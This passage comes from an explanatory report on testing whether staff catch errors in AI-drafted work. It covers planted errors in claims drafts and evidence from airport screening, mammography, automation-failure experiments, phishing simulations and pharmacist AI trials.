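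The calculation assumes that the checker gives a graded score, since a pass or fail discards some of the evidence. It is also better suited to a tool that inspects work than to one that produces it. The claims tool writes the draft that the handler checks, so the office cannot simply subtract one squared score from the other. It can still compare its staff's performance with and without the tool.

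Even a fairly large test leaves a lot of uncertainty. Gan and Gan calculate that with 100 wrong cases and 100 correct ones, the standard error of *d′* is about 0.25 for staff who catch half the errors. The true value could easily be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.1, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 31% to 69% at the same false-alarm rate. With 400 correct cases instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.16.

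A few questions after the work is done can also help to explain a miss. Peh and colleagues switch the AI off once a candidate has submitted her work, then ask her what the work says or does. They mark her answer right if it describes the work correctly, even when the work itself is wrong. A handler who can explain that the £2,050 in the draft is the full price of the bicycle less £250 has read the draft but may not know the policy. One who has no idea how the tool got that figure probably did not check it.

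### How often a test mislabels people

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 staff, and 900 of them are careful and catch 90% of planted errors. The other 100 are over-reliant and catch 50%. The organisation plants two errors for each person and flags anyone who misses at least one.

A careful person has a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two, so the test flags 171 of the 900 careful people. It also flags 75 of the 100 over-reliant people, and the other 25 pass. Only about 30% of the people flagged are over-reliant, because careful people far outnumber them.

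More planted errors help a great deal:

| Planted errors per person | Flag anyone who catches | Careful staff flagged, of 900 | Over-reliant staff flagged, of 100 | Over-reliant share of those flagged | Items per person at one error per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 or fewer | 171 | 75 | 30% | 2,000 |
| 5 | 3 or fewer | 73 | 81 | 53% | 5,000 |
| 10 | 6 or fewer | 12 | 83 | 88% | 10,000 |
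| 20 | 14 or fewer | 10 | 98 | 91% | 20,000 |

In the email example from Hunter and colleagues, the hospital marks a doctor as potentially over-reliant after a single miss. If doctors were like the staff in the table, about 36% of those marked would be over-reliant. That may be acceptable if the doctor only gets a message telling her what she missed, but it would be a poor basis for sending her on a course. At the rate Hunter and colleagues suggest, one planted error per thousand emails, a doctor who handles 50 drafts a day would need 400 working days to reach 20 planted errors. The insurance office plants errors more often, but it would still need 40 weeks.

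A perfect score can mislead too. Peh and colleagues calculate how many times in a row an AI has to fail a test question before they can be confident that it rarely passes, and the same arithmetic applies to a person's misses. A handler who catches five errors out of five might still miss up to 45% of errors in the long run. Ten out of ten lowers that limit to 26%, and it takes 29 out of 29 to bring it below 10%.

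The table also makes over-reliant staff look easier to identify than they are, because real staff do not divide into people who catch 90% of errors and people who catch 50%. If the over-reliant group caught 75%, the test with 20 errors would flag only 38 of the 100 people in that group.

Radiology has an example of this problem. In *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014) looked at three years of screening mammograms read by four radiologists at one American practice. They compared each radiologist's cancer detection rate with a benchmark of 2.4 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, which about 90% of American radiologists exceed. Two of the four fell below the benchmark in one of the three years, but all four were clearly above it over the three years combined.

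The radiologists read about 1,900 screening mammograms a year each. Burnside and colleagues calculated that a typical radiologist, who finds 4.4 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, would have to read 2,770 before anyone could be 95% confident that she met the benchmark for detecting cancer. Those 2,770 mammograms would include only about 12 cancers that she found. It would take 120 mammograms to be equally confident that she was not calling back too many women, because callbacks are much more common than cancers.

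These were real cancers, so a radiologist's rate depended partly on how many of her patients had cancer. Planted errors avoid that difficulty because the tester knows how many each person saw, but small numbers are still a problem. Pooling three years of results gives larger numbers, but the average may describe how someone used to work, and an office may have replaced its AI tool twice in that time.

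### How many tests airports need

The best evidence on how many planted items a score requires comes from threat image projection (TIP). *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from the cabin baggage checkpoints of one European airport, covering 1,199,838 fictional threats and 728 screeners.

Buser and colleagues estimated the reliability of screeners' hit rates, meaning the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than from chance. They randomly split each screener's results from the same period into two halves and measured how closely the two hit rates agreed across all screeners. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

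Reliability rises with the number of threats, and a formula from 1910, the Spearman–Brown formula, predicts by how much. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the first half-year, 93 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. According to the formula, a reliability of 0.8 takes 159 threats, about 1.7 times as many, and 0.9 takes 357, nearly four times as many. The formula's predictions closely matched the reliabilities that Buser and colleagues measured directly.

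Over the four years, a screener needed an average of 125 threats for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Buser and colleagues cite the usual advice that 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. Results that have consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining, should reach at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. The average screener saw 345 threats in six months, so the airport could often meet the 0.8 standard in that time but seldom the 0.9 standard.

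An office that plants errors far less often cannot realistically collect as many test results as the airport did. The airport put a fictional threat into 2.9% of bags, so reaching 125 threats took about 4,300 bags. At one planted error per thousand items, reaching 125 errors would take 125,000 items, and a doctor who handles 50 drafts a day would need more than ten years to get through them.

A test for office staff may not need as many errors as one for airport screeners, though. A test's reliability depends on how much the people taking it differ, and the screeners had all passed the same selection, training and certification. If some handlers in an office check everything and others check almost nothing, a short test will tell them apart more easily.

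At the airport, the average hit rate rose over the four years and went above 90% in the later periods. Most screeners were then near the top of the scale, so their scores differed little, which is known as a ceiling effect. As the screeners became more alike, the number of threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the eighth. More than half of the screeners did not see that many, and none saw the 728 needed for a reliability of 0.9.

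Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had grown familiar with the pictures. They advise airports to replace the easiest pictures when the average hit rate gets close to 90%. Replacing them makes sense if the airport wants to rank its screeners. But if everyone really catches 95% of realistic threats, low test reliability is not a concern, because there are few poor screeners to find.

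The study has no false-alarm rates because the software recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners rejected in total, and they rejected many of those for good reasons, such as a bottle of liquid over the limit. Buser and colleagues therefore could not calculate *d′*, and a screener who readily rejected bags would have scored well.

### Whether the score applies to real errors

A very reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting artificial pictures. Buser and colleagues checked for this with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items in their bags through the same airport's checkpoints. Screeners caught 79% of these items.

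Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation above the average had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item in a covert test. For a typical covert test, that would raise the chance of success from 79% to about 85%. The difficulty of the item mattered much more. After allowing for the type of item and the checkpoint, the odds of catching the most difficult items were almost 90% lower than for the easiest ones.

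This is good evidence that planted items measure something real, but it comes from one airport. Buser and colleagues mention an earlier study that found a moderate correlation between TIP and covert tests in one set of data and none in another. They also averaged each screener's TIP results from the six months both before and after each covert test, so they showed that the two scores are correlated, but not that one can be used to predict the other.

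Hit rates were higher in TIP than in the covert tests, probably because some projected images look artificial and are easy to spot. A screener who scores 90% in TIP should therefore not expect to catch 90% of real weapons. The score is more useful for comparing screeners, or one year with another, than for estimating how many real threats get through.

Errors planted in AI output may also be easier or harder to notice than the tool's own mistakes, and nobody has published a comparison like the airport's for staff who check AI output. An office could make a rough comparison by checking whether the handlers who miss planted errors also approved more of the claims it later had to reopen.

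Planted errors also test handlers only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, as Gan and Gan point out. The office should record a separate hit rate for each kind and weight it by how often the tool makes that kind of error, although weighting can't account for kinds the office has never noticed. Suppose handlers catch 90% of missed limits and 40% of payments to the wrong person. If the coordinator plants equal numbers of both, the overall hit rate is 65%. But if 70% of the tool's real errors are missed limits and the rest are payments to the wrong person, handlers catch about 75% of the real errors.

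### What the office can do with its results

The 12 handlers caught 58 of 72 planted errors, or 81%. Allowing for chance, the team's true hit rate for errors like these is probably between about 70% and 90%. If the manager had assumed that the handlers caught nearly everything, this estimate is precise enough to show that they do not, and he can add a second check for large payments.

This estimate assumes that the coordinator planted many different errors. If all 12 handlers got the same six claims, she has learned only how people respond to those six errors, and one unusually hard claim could lower the result. Peh and colleagues note that in tests of practical work, a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get.

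The team's results can also show a trend, but only a large one. If the errors stay equally hard to catch, next quarter's hit rate would have to fall from 81% to about 66% before chance became an unlikely explanation. After a year of testing, the office could detect a change about half that size.

Very different teams can have the same average. If the average is 80%, all 12 handlers might catch about 80% of errors, or ten might catch 90% and two only 30%. The result of the handler who caught two out of six could mean that the team is of the second kind. But even if everyone really caught 80%, there would be almost a one in five chance that at least one of the 12 would do that badly. Her result justifies a conversation and perhaps some help with the policy, but disciplining her for it would be unfair.

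The coordinator can find out more about her in less than 40 weeks. Burnside and colleagues suggest using results from ordinary work to identify possible underperformers, then giving those people a separate test with many more cancers than usual. The office could give the handler 100 old claims, 20 of them with errors, which would take her two and a half days at her normal pace. The office should include some claims without a draft to see how she does alone, and count her false alarms on the 80 correct ones.

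A worker would probably check more carefully than usual in an announced test. If she still missed eight of the 20 errors in the tool's drafts, but got similar claims right without a draft, the office would have good evidence that she relies too much on the tool. If she caught 19, the office would know that she can find errors when she looks for them, but not whether she looks for them in her everyday work.

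## Whether being tested makes people catch more errors

Broadbent and Wilkinson hoped in 1964 that artificial signals would make watchkeepers better at their work. The insurance office's manager wants to use planted errors to find out how many of the tool's mistakes his 12 claims handlers catch, and he may also hope that the planted errors will raise that number.

Testing could make people catch more errors in three ways. Planted errors make errors more common, so handlers may look harder because they expect to find something. The message after each planted error gives handlers feedback, which they seldom get on an ordinary claim. And a handler who has approved a wrong payment has experienced the tool failing, which may affect her more than a warning that it can fail. The office uses all three at once, but researchers have mostly studied them separately.

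### Making errors less rare

People searching for targets miss a larger share of them when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that making targets rare can by itself raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%. People who seldom see a target want more evidence before they report one, and they may also stop searching sooner.

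Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for this effect in a working hospital. They gave 100 mammograms fictitious names and added them to the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the mammograms showed a cancer, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours and missed 12% of the same cancers on average. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

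The two settings differed in more than rarity. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment, and calling back a healthy woman had no consequences. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is reasonable, but they do not address the consequences of a needless callback, which might have made radiologists more reluctant to call women back in the clinic. They called back 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

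These figures give a *d′* of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session. With only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, that difference could also be due to chance. The experiment therefore does not show whether the radiologists got better at telling cancers from healthy tissue or just became more willing to call women back.

The study by Evans and colleagues does not show that planting cancers helps radiologists find them. Radiologists missed 30% of cancers when planted cases raised the share of mammograms with a cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. The researchers planted the cases slowly so that they could measure ordinary performance without changing it. The miss rate was lower when half the mammograms showed a cancer, which no screening service could arrange.

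An office that plants errors in 0.1% of its drafts should therefore expect very little improvement from making errors more common. Suppose the claims tool gets one draft in 200 wrong. The planted errors raise the share of wrong drafts from 0.5% to 0.6%. A handler who sees 40 drafts a day meets a planted error about once every five weeks and is unlikely to notice the increase.

If errors were planted in 3% of drafts, she would see about six a week, and the share of wrong drafts would rise sevenfold, to 3.5%. She might well start to expect them. But the coordinator would have to plant, hold and restore about 14 drafts a day for the 12 handlers, instead of one every two days. Airports manage a similar rate because they use software to do this.

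Even 3% may not be enough to help people catch more errors. Caruso and colleagues collected 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing rare targets, which appeared in 1% to 30% of items, with targets that appeared in 40% to 60%. These experiments show that people catch very common targets more easily than rare ones, but they provide little evidence about whether people catch more at 3.5% than at 0.5%.

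In later experiments, researchers planted extra targets to see whether people would find more of the real ones. In the letter-search experiments by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with planted Ts to 250 ordinary ones, a T appeared in 25% of all displays, and students found more of the real Ts. They seldom reported a T that was not there, so they had not simply become readier to say yes. But they saw two planted Ts for every real one. If the claims office did the same, it would plant errors in 1% of drafts, and nobody knows whether that would work when the real errors are so much rarer than the Ts were.

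A further experiment, in which Becker and colleagues tracked students' eyes, suggests why planting a letter mainly helped students find similar ones. Students' eyes went more readily to shapes that resembled the letters planted most often, but the planted letters did not make them inspect more of each display.

In a more realistic comparison, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. That is a demanding standard because a second reader doubles the work, so test cases could fall short of it and still improve on a single reader working without them.

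People may also catch more errors when they know someone is watching. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which video recording improved detection overall, although people still missed more targets when targets were rare. Handlers who know that a test could come at any time might check every draft a little more carefully. That benefit would not depend on how many errors the coordinator plants, at least until handlers worked out how seldom she plants them.

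### Telling people how they did

Feedback on every item can make rare errors harder to catch, because people learn from it that nearly everything is fine. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people looked for road hazards or abnormal blood cells. The prevalence effect, in which people miss a target more often when it is rare, appeared when the researchers told people after each item whether they were right, and largely disappeared when they did not. In the blood-cell experiments, this was true of experts as well as novices.

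The effect is different if people get feedback only while targets are common. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments that interrupted a long search for rare targets with a short burst of common ones. People received feedback only during the burst, and afterwards they kept reporting targets more readily, even though targets were rare again. They seem to have judged how common targets were from the burst.

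This suggests that the claims office should tell handlers about the planted errors but be careful about sharing general statistics. A monthly report that 836 of a handler's 840 drafts were correct would be accurate, but would also remind her how rarely her checking finds an error.

Becker and colleagues tested whether the message after a planted letter was necessary and concluded that the benefit came mainly from making the target seem more common. An office probably still needs the message, though. A student who sees a T knows it is there, but a handler who approves a wrong payment will think the draft was correct unless somebody tells her otherwise.

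### Letting people experience a failure

Psychologists in Berlin have studied what happens after an automated system fails. Participants supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid by clicking on gauges and graphs, but they also had two small side tasks.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the instructions. They warned all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students. For the other half, it twice raised no alarm for a real fault. The experimenter went over these students' results with them after each part of the training, so they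 knew what had happened.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to raise an alarm for the tenth. The fault was missed by 80% of the students who had only received a warning, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. These students had also been checking the gauges more often while everything seemed normal, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

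When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did almost equally well. The second group seems to have learned from one failure during the test what it had not learned from the warning. This suggests that a planted error may be no more effective than a real one, but it can ensure that the first failure a handler experiences harms nobody.

Experiencing missed alarms in training reduced students' omission errors but not their commission errors. At the end of the test, the aid raised an alarm but named the wrong fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Those who had experienced missed alarms did so about as often as the others.

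Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 2006, that used the opposite training. Students who had seen the aid name the wrong fault checked its diagnoses more carefully afterwards but did not check more often when the aid was silent. People seem to judge each function of a system separately. This is sensible, since a system can do one well and another badly, but it limits what they learn from any one test.

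In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) studied how 88 engineering students responded to wrong diagnoses from an automated aid. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Again, everyone had received a warning beforehand.

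The numbers are so small that the size of the benefit is very uncertain. But the students with an early failure also checked more of the relevant gauges throughout the session (97% compared with 92%), so the result does not depend entirely on those 11 errors.

The 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis did so for different reasons. Six had not checked everything they needed to. Five had looked at all the relevant readings, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway and could not clearly explain why. A record of which documents a claims handler opened would likewise not show whether she had taken in the policy limit.

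The main lesson for the claims office is that the coordinator should plant both wrong payments and missing warnings if the office relies on the tool to propose payments and flag suspicious claims. So far, she has planted only wrong payments, which may teach handlers to check proposed payments but not to notice a suspicious claim that the tool failed to flag. She should plant both even though removing a warning safely is harder than changing a figure. Bahner and colleagues similarly recommend training people on the possible failures of every function they rely on.

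The Berlin results probably reflect favourable conditions for learning from an aid's failures. The students had spent hours learning to diagnose faults without the aid, so they could catch its mistakes once they looked. They also had only one session in which to become complacent.

### What simulated phishing has shown

The largest experiments on testing staff at work use simulated phishing emails. Staff who click the link usually see a page that explains the test and gives a short lesson. In the best experiments, only a randomly chosen group gets the lesson.

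Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a phishing-training experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Each of the 19,789 staff included received one fake phishing email a month for eight months, with ten different emails used in all. Four groups got different kinds of lesson when they clicked, and a fifth saw only a "page not found" error.

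People in the groups with lessons clicked less often, but only by about 1.7 percentage points on average. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of people clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, and 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy.

More than half of the visits to the lesson page ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the lessons. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who received one but didn't finish it. They may have learned something, or been more careful to begin with.

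An earlier experiment found that training made employees fall for more phishing emails. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied more than 14,000 employees of a large company, who each received eight fake emails over 15 months. Half were shown a training page after falling for one. That half went on to click 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155.

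Answers to a questionnaire afterwards suggest a possible explanation. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just stopped a real attack. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

If a message about a planted error mentions only that the office stopped the wrong payment, a claims handler may conclude that the office would always stop one. The message therefore needs to make clear that the coordinator caught this payment only because she had planted the error, and that a payment with a real error would have gone to the bank.

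In a further experiment, reported in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which part of the process helps. They sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Of those who failed, some saw a training page, some got an email the next morning saying that another failure would mean compulsory training, some got both, and a control group got neither.

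Among people who fell for at least one fake email, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw only the training page and 1.5% of those who got only the email. Since the email taught nothing but worked about as well as the training page, the researchers concluded that people benefit from the reminder rather than the lesson. But the email also went to each person's manager, so embarrassment may have contributed. Sending people to the training page the next day worked about as well as showing it at once, and promising them a box of chocolates for reporting fake emails made no detectable difference.

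Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, used records of 17 fake emails sent to staff at an American university, 19,341 people in all. Everyone who clicked on a fake email was shown a lesson. They estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson made a person between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next one. Because everyone who clicked got the lesson, the researchers had to use statistical methods to separate its effect from some people's constant tendency to click more, so their result deserves less weight than the randomised experiments. They also found that the harmful effect largely disappeared when the lesson explained how the email had played on people's emotions or told them exactly how to report one. A message to a claims handler should probably be as specific, for example by telling her to compare each item with the limit in the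 policy rather than to take more care.

Some reports are much more positive. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies for a year and reports that the success rate of fake emails nearly halved within six months and that people who got feedback were 70% less likely to repeat an unsafe action. Such figures are hard to interpret without an untrained comparison group, because the fake emails may have become easier to spot and most people who fail once would pass the next test anyway. In the Swiss control group, at least two-thirds of the people who fell for one fake email did not fall for another, although nobody had told them about their mistake.

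Together, the randomised experiments suggest that a short automated lesson changes behaviour only slightly, and not always for the better. They do not show whether testing staff is better than not testing them, because the comparison groups also received the fake emails.

Spotting a fake email also differs from checking AI output. A person who is too busy to open a fake email passes the test, but a claims handler has to deal with every draft and cannot delete one just because it looks odd. Most of a draft is usually right, and finding the one wrong figure takes knowledge of the policy as well as attention.

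Other differences could make planted errors more effective than fake emails. The handler has seen the same tool produce hundreds of correct drafts, so a failure may change her view of it more than another scam would change her view of email. An AI tool may also repeat its mistakes, while scammers keep changing their tricks, so a lesson about the limit on single items could stay useful longer. And a ten-minute conversation with the coordinator may teach her more than a web page that most people close within seconds.

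Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun found that putting a warning above suspicious emails, which is much simpler than training, reduced dangerous actions by about two-thirds. However, the company put these warnings only on the fake emails, which may have given them away. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* recommends technical protection such as password managers that work only on the correct website. The claims office could likewise have its payment software compare each item with the policy limit. For an error the office already knows about, that would probably prevent more wrong payments than repeatedly testing whether handlers notice it.

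### How long an improvement lasts

Most of the evidence for improvement covers minutes or hours. Becker and colleagues measured students' performance while the planted letters were still appearing, so their results do not show what happens when the planting stops. Reichenbach and colleagues found that the effect of an early failure lasted through a two-hour session. Students' trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking it almost as thoroughly as before.

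A claims handler gets through 20 drafts in half a day. If one draft in 400 has a planted error, she sees about 20 times as many correct drafts between failures as the Berlin students did. The findings on programmers who used a coding agent are less encouraging. Their extra vigilance after a visible failure seemed to fade after one correct task, though that result comes from very few people.

Estimates from phishing research are somewhat longer. Lain, Jost and colleagues cite earlier work that found the effect of a phishing exercise lasts roughly 10 to 30 days. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which scores on security quizzes had fallen back after one month in one case and four or five months in others. In their own data, staff who had completed the compulsory annual course within the past month failed phishing tests about as often as those overdue to repeat it.

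If a planted error works mainly as a reminder, and the reminder lasts two or three weeks, the office's rate of one per handler every two weeks is about right. In the hospital example from Hunter and colleagues, a doctor would meet one every four weeks, which may be too long a gap. This is a rough guide at best, because the estimates come from fake emails and quizzes rather than from checking automated work.

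Tests may also keep people alert without keeping them skilled. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, at several medical centres. After the centres introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may have changed as well. But if people do lose skill when a tool does most of a task for them, two planted errors a month are unlikely to restore it. A handler who seldom works out a payment herself might be willing to check the tool's figure but no longer able to.

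### The trial that nobody has run

In the closest published experiment with users of generative AI, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people produced diagrams with the help of an AI system that was set to make errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. People who saw more errors used the AI less. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment did not measure whether people catch errors.

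This confirms that people respond to planted errors, but using a tool less doesn't mean checking it better. Someone who stops using a tool avoids its mistakes but also loses its correct answers. The error rates were also far higher than an employer would use.

The trial that Hunter and colleagues proposed in 2024 would address the question more directly. About 150 medical students would answer questions alone, with AI advice, or with AI advice and a drill followed by feedback. Even without a drill, the advice might occasionally be wrong, because the AI would sometimes lack information the students had.

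The researchers would then look for questions that the students working alone got right more often than those with AI advice, because the advice seems to have misled people on those questions. If the drill group had fewer such questions, the drill would have reduced over-reliance. If that group did worse overall, its members might have started rejecting good advice. Hunter and colleagues also mention a possible fourth group, which would get the deliberately wrong advice but no feedback. Comparing it with the group that got feedback would show whether the feedback matters.

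Counting questions this way is a rather crude measure, because even if the advice made no difference, the students working alone would do better on nearly half of the questions by chance. It would be better to choose in advance questions the AI got wrong and compare how often each group answered them correctly.

The trial could detect only a fairly large effect. Suppose the AI is wrong on ten questions, students without a drill get half of those right, and students' true rates typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points. With 50 students per group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 12 points. That would be enough if drills worked as well as the failures in the Berlin experiments did. To detect an improvement of two points, similar to the effect of the phishing lessons, the trial would need nearly 1,900 students per group.

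A large employer could run a more useful trial with its own staff by randomly choosing half of 400 claims handlers to receive planted errors and messages for six months and leaving the other half alone. It could not measure the share of errors the second group caught during that time, because planting errors for them would make them a second test group. In the following month, it could plant five errors for everyone, correct the claims without telling the handlers, and withhold all results until the month was over.

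If handlers catch about 80% of errors, and their true rates typically differ from that by about ten points, this trial could detect an improvement of about six points. The employer should include some kinds of error that the first group had not met, to find out whether those handlers had become more careful in general or had only learned to recognise the earlier errors. It could also delay the final round by three months for a random half of each group, to see how much of any improvement remained.

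## False alarms and time spent on needless checking

Testing has drawbacks even when it makes people catch more errors. A handler who has just missed a planted error may check the next hundred drafts very carefully, although nearly all of them are correct, and may start changing payments that were right. Rejecting correct output is under-reliance, and Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could cause it. They give the example of a doctor who rejects an AI system's accurate diagnosis, with possibly fatal results.

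Planted errors encourage under-reliance because they make the tool look worse than it is. If the claims tool gets one draft in 200 wrong and the coordinator plants errors in another 3%, the tool will appear to get about one in 29 wrong. Scoring handlers only on the errors they catch makes this worse, because it rewards them for rejecting every draft.

### Objecting more and judging better

A handler who simply objects on weaker evidence catches more errors but also rejects more correct drafts, so her *d′* (how well she tells faulty drafts from correct ones) stays the same.

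Peh and colleagues give a formula for how much evidence she should want. In a simplified form, she should object when what she sees is at least *β* times as likely in a wrong draft as in a correct one:

*β* = (share of drafts that are correct / share that are wrong) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose a false alarm wastes 10 minutes and a missed error wastes 600. If one draft in 200 is wrong, *β* is 199 × 10/600, or about 3.3. If the coordinator plants errors in another 3% of drafts, and the handler treats them like real ones, *β* falls to about 0.46. The handler would then object even when the evidence somewhat suggests the draft is correct.

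Ana, whose *d′* is 2.5, would catch 94% of wrong drafts instead of 78%, but she would also reject 17% of correct ones instead of 4%. For each extra real error she caught, she would reject about 160 more correct drafts, wasting 1,600 minutes to prevent 600 minutes of harm. A manager who looked only at her hit rate would miss this loss. At the office's actual rate of one planted error in 400 drafts, her false-alarm rate would rise only to about 6%. These figures assume that she adjusts perfectly to how often errors appear, which real people may not do.

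A trial with pharmacists shows both kinds of change. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 pharmacists to compare a photograph of a filled medicine bottle with a picture of the right pills, then accept or reject the bottle. Each did 100 checks alone and 100 with an AI system. The AI showed all the pharmacists ticks and crosses for features such as colour and shape, and also showed half of them a chart of how certain it was.

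The AI normally identifies more than 98% of pills correctly. The researchers deliberately included many pictures that it got wrong, which lowered its accuracy to 79%. Its advice to accept or reject was wrong in 18 of the 100 cases. The last three rows of this table combine the reported results for all 100 cases.

| | No AI | Ticks and crosses | Ticks, crosses and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bottles rejected when the AI advised rejecting | 81% | 92% | 96% |
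| Wrong bottles rejected when the AI advised accepting | 81% | 77% | 83% |
| Correct bottles rejected when the AI advised accepting | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Correct bottles rejected when the AI advised rejecting | 5% | 19% | 14% |
| All wrong bottles rejected | 81% | 91% | 95% |
| All correct bottles rejected | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| *d′* | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

With ticks and crosses, pharmacists rejected more of the wrong bottles and no more of the correct ones, so the AI seems to have helped them tell the two apart. This comparison is less certain because they checked different pictures without the AI. The chart mainly made them more likely to reject bottles, whether wrong or correct. *d′* hardly changed, and overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 93.1% compared with 94.2%.

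Lester and colleagues still prefer the chart, because giving a patient the wrong pills is much worse than checking a bottle twice. That is a sensible reason to want people to object more readily, but there is little evidence for their finding that the chart protected pharmacists when the AI wrongly advised accepting a bottle. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the difference was 25 correct decisions against 23, each out of 30.

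The trial also shows that false alarms can come from trusting the tool as well as from distrusting it. When the AI wrongly advised rejecting a correct bottle, pharmacists rejected it far more often than when they worked without the AI, because some of them followed the advice. If handlers at a claims office are sending back correct work, the office should find out whether they distrust the tool or are following its bad advice.

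Wrong advice also took up time. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an eye-tracking analysis of the same trial, found that pharmacists typically looked at the photograph of the bottle for 1.30 seconds when the advice was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right. The advice may not explain the whole difference, because an AI system is more likely to confuse pills that look alike, and people also take longer to tell such pills apart.

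### How people react to a failure they have seen

People can lose confidence in a good system after watching it make ordinary mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with more than 2,300 people. Participants used data to predict how well business students had done or how American states ranked for airline passengers. They then chose whether to bet on a statistical model's predictions or on a person's, usually their own. Before choosing, some saw a series of the model's predictions next to the true results.

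The model beat the human forecasters in every experiment, but its predictions were never perfect. People who had seen those predictions were less likely to bet on the model than people who had not. In three of the four experiments that compared these groups, this was clearly true even of people who had seen the model do better than the human. Seeing the human's larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

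Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that the study by Dietvorst and colleagues is about what happens after people see an algorithm err, though others have cited it as a study of how often people use algorithms in general. This makes it more relevant to planted errors, which show people failures they might otherwise never have seen. However, the participants made a single choice between the model and a person for all the predictions that counted. A claims handler has to keep using the tool, and she can respond to a failure by checking more drafts instead of rejecting more of them.

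In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) asked 50 pharmacists to rate their trust in a pill-checking AI from 0 to 100 after each bottle. The rating changed by an average of 15.8 points when the AI had been wrong and 3.0 points when it had been right. Both changes shrank as the session went on.

If a planted error lowers trust by about as much as five correct drafts restore, a handler who sees 400 drafts between planted errors has plenty of time to regain it. But Kim and colleagues had also lowered the AI's accuracy to 79%, and they note that an error may have more effect on people who rarely see one. They measured trust but did not show that pharmacists who trusted the AI less then rejected more correct bottles.

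People do not always overreact to errors. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants watched an AI tool attempt ten tasks, then bid for the chance to use it on another task and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents among those who saw one error, 24 cents among those who saw three, and 21 cents among those who saw five. From one error to five, the tool's apparent success rate fell by almost half, from 90% to 50%, but bids fell by less than a quarter.

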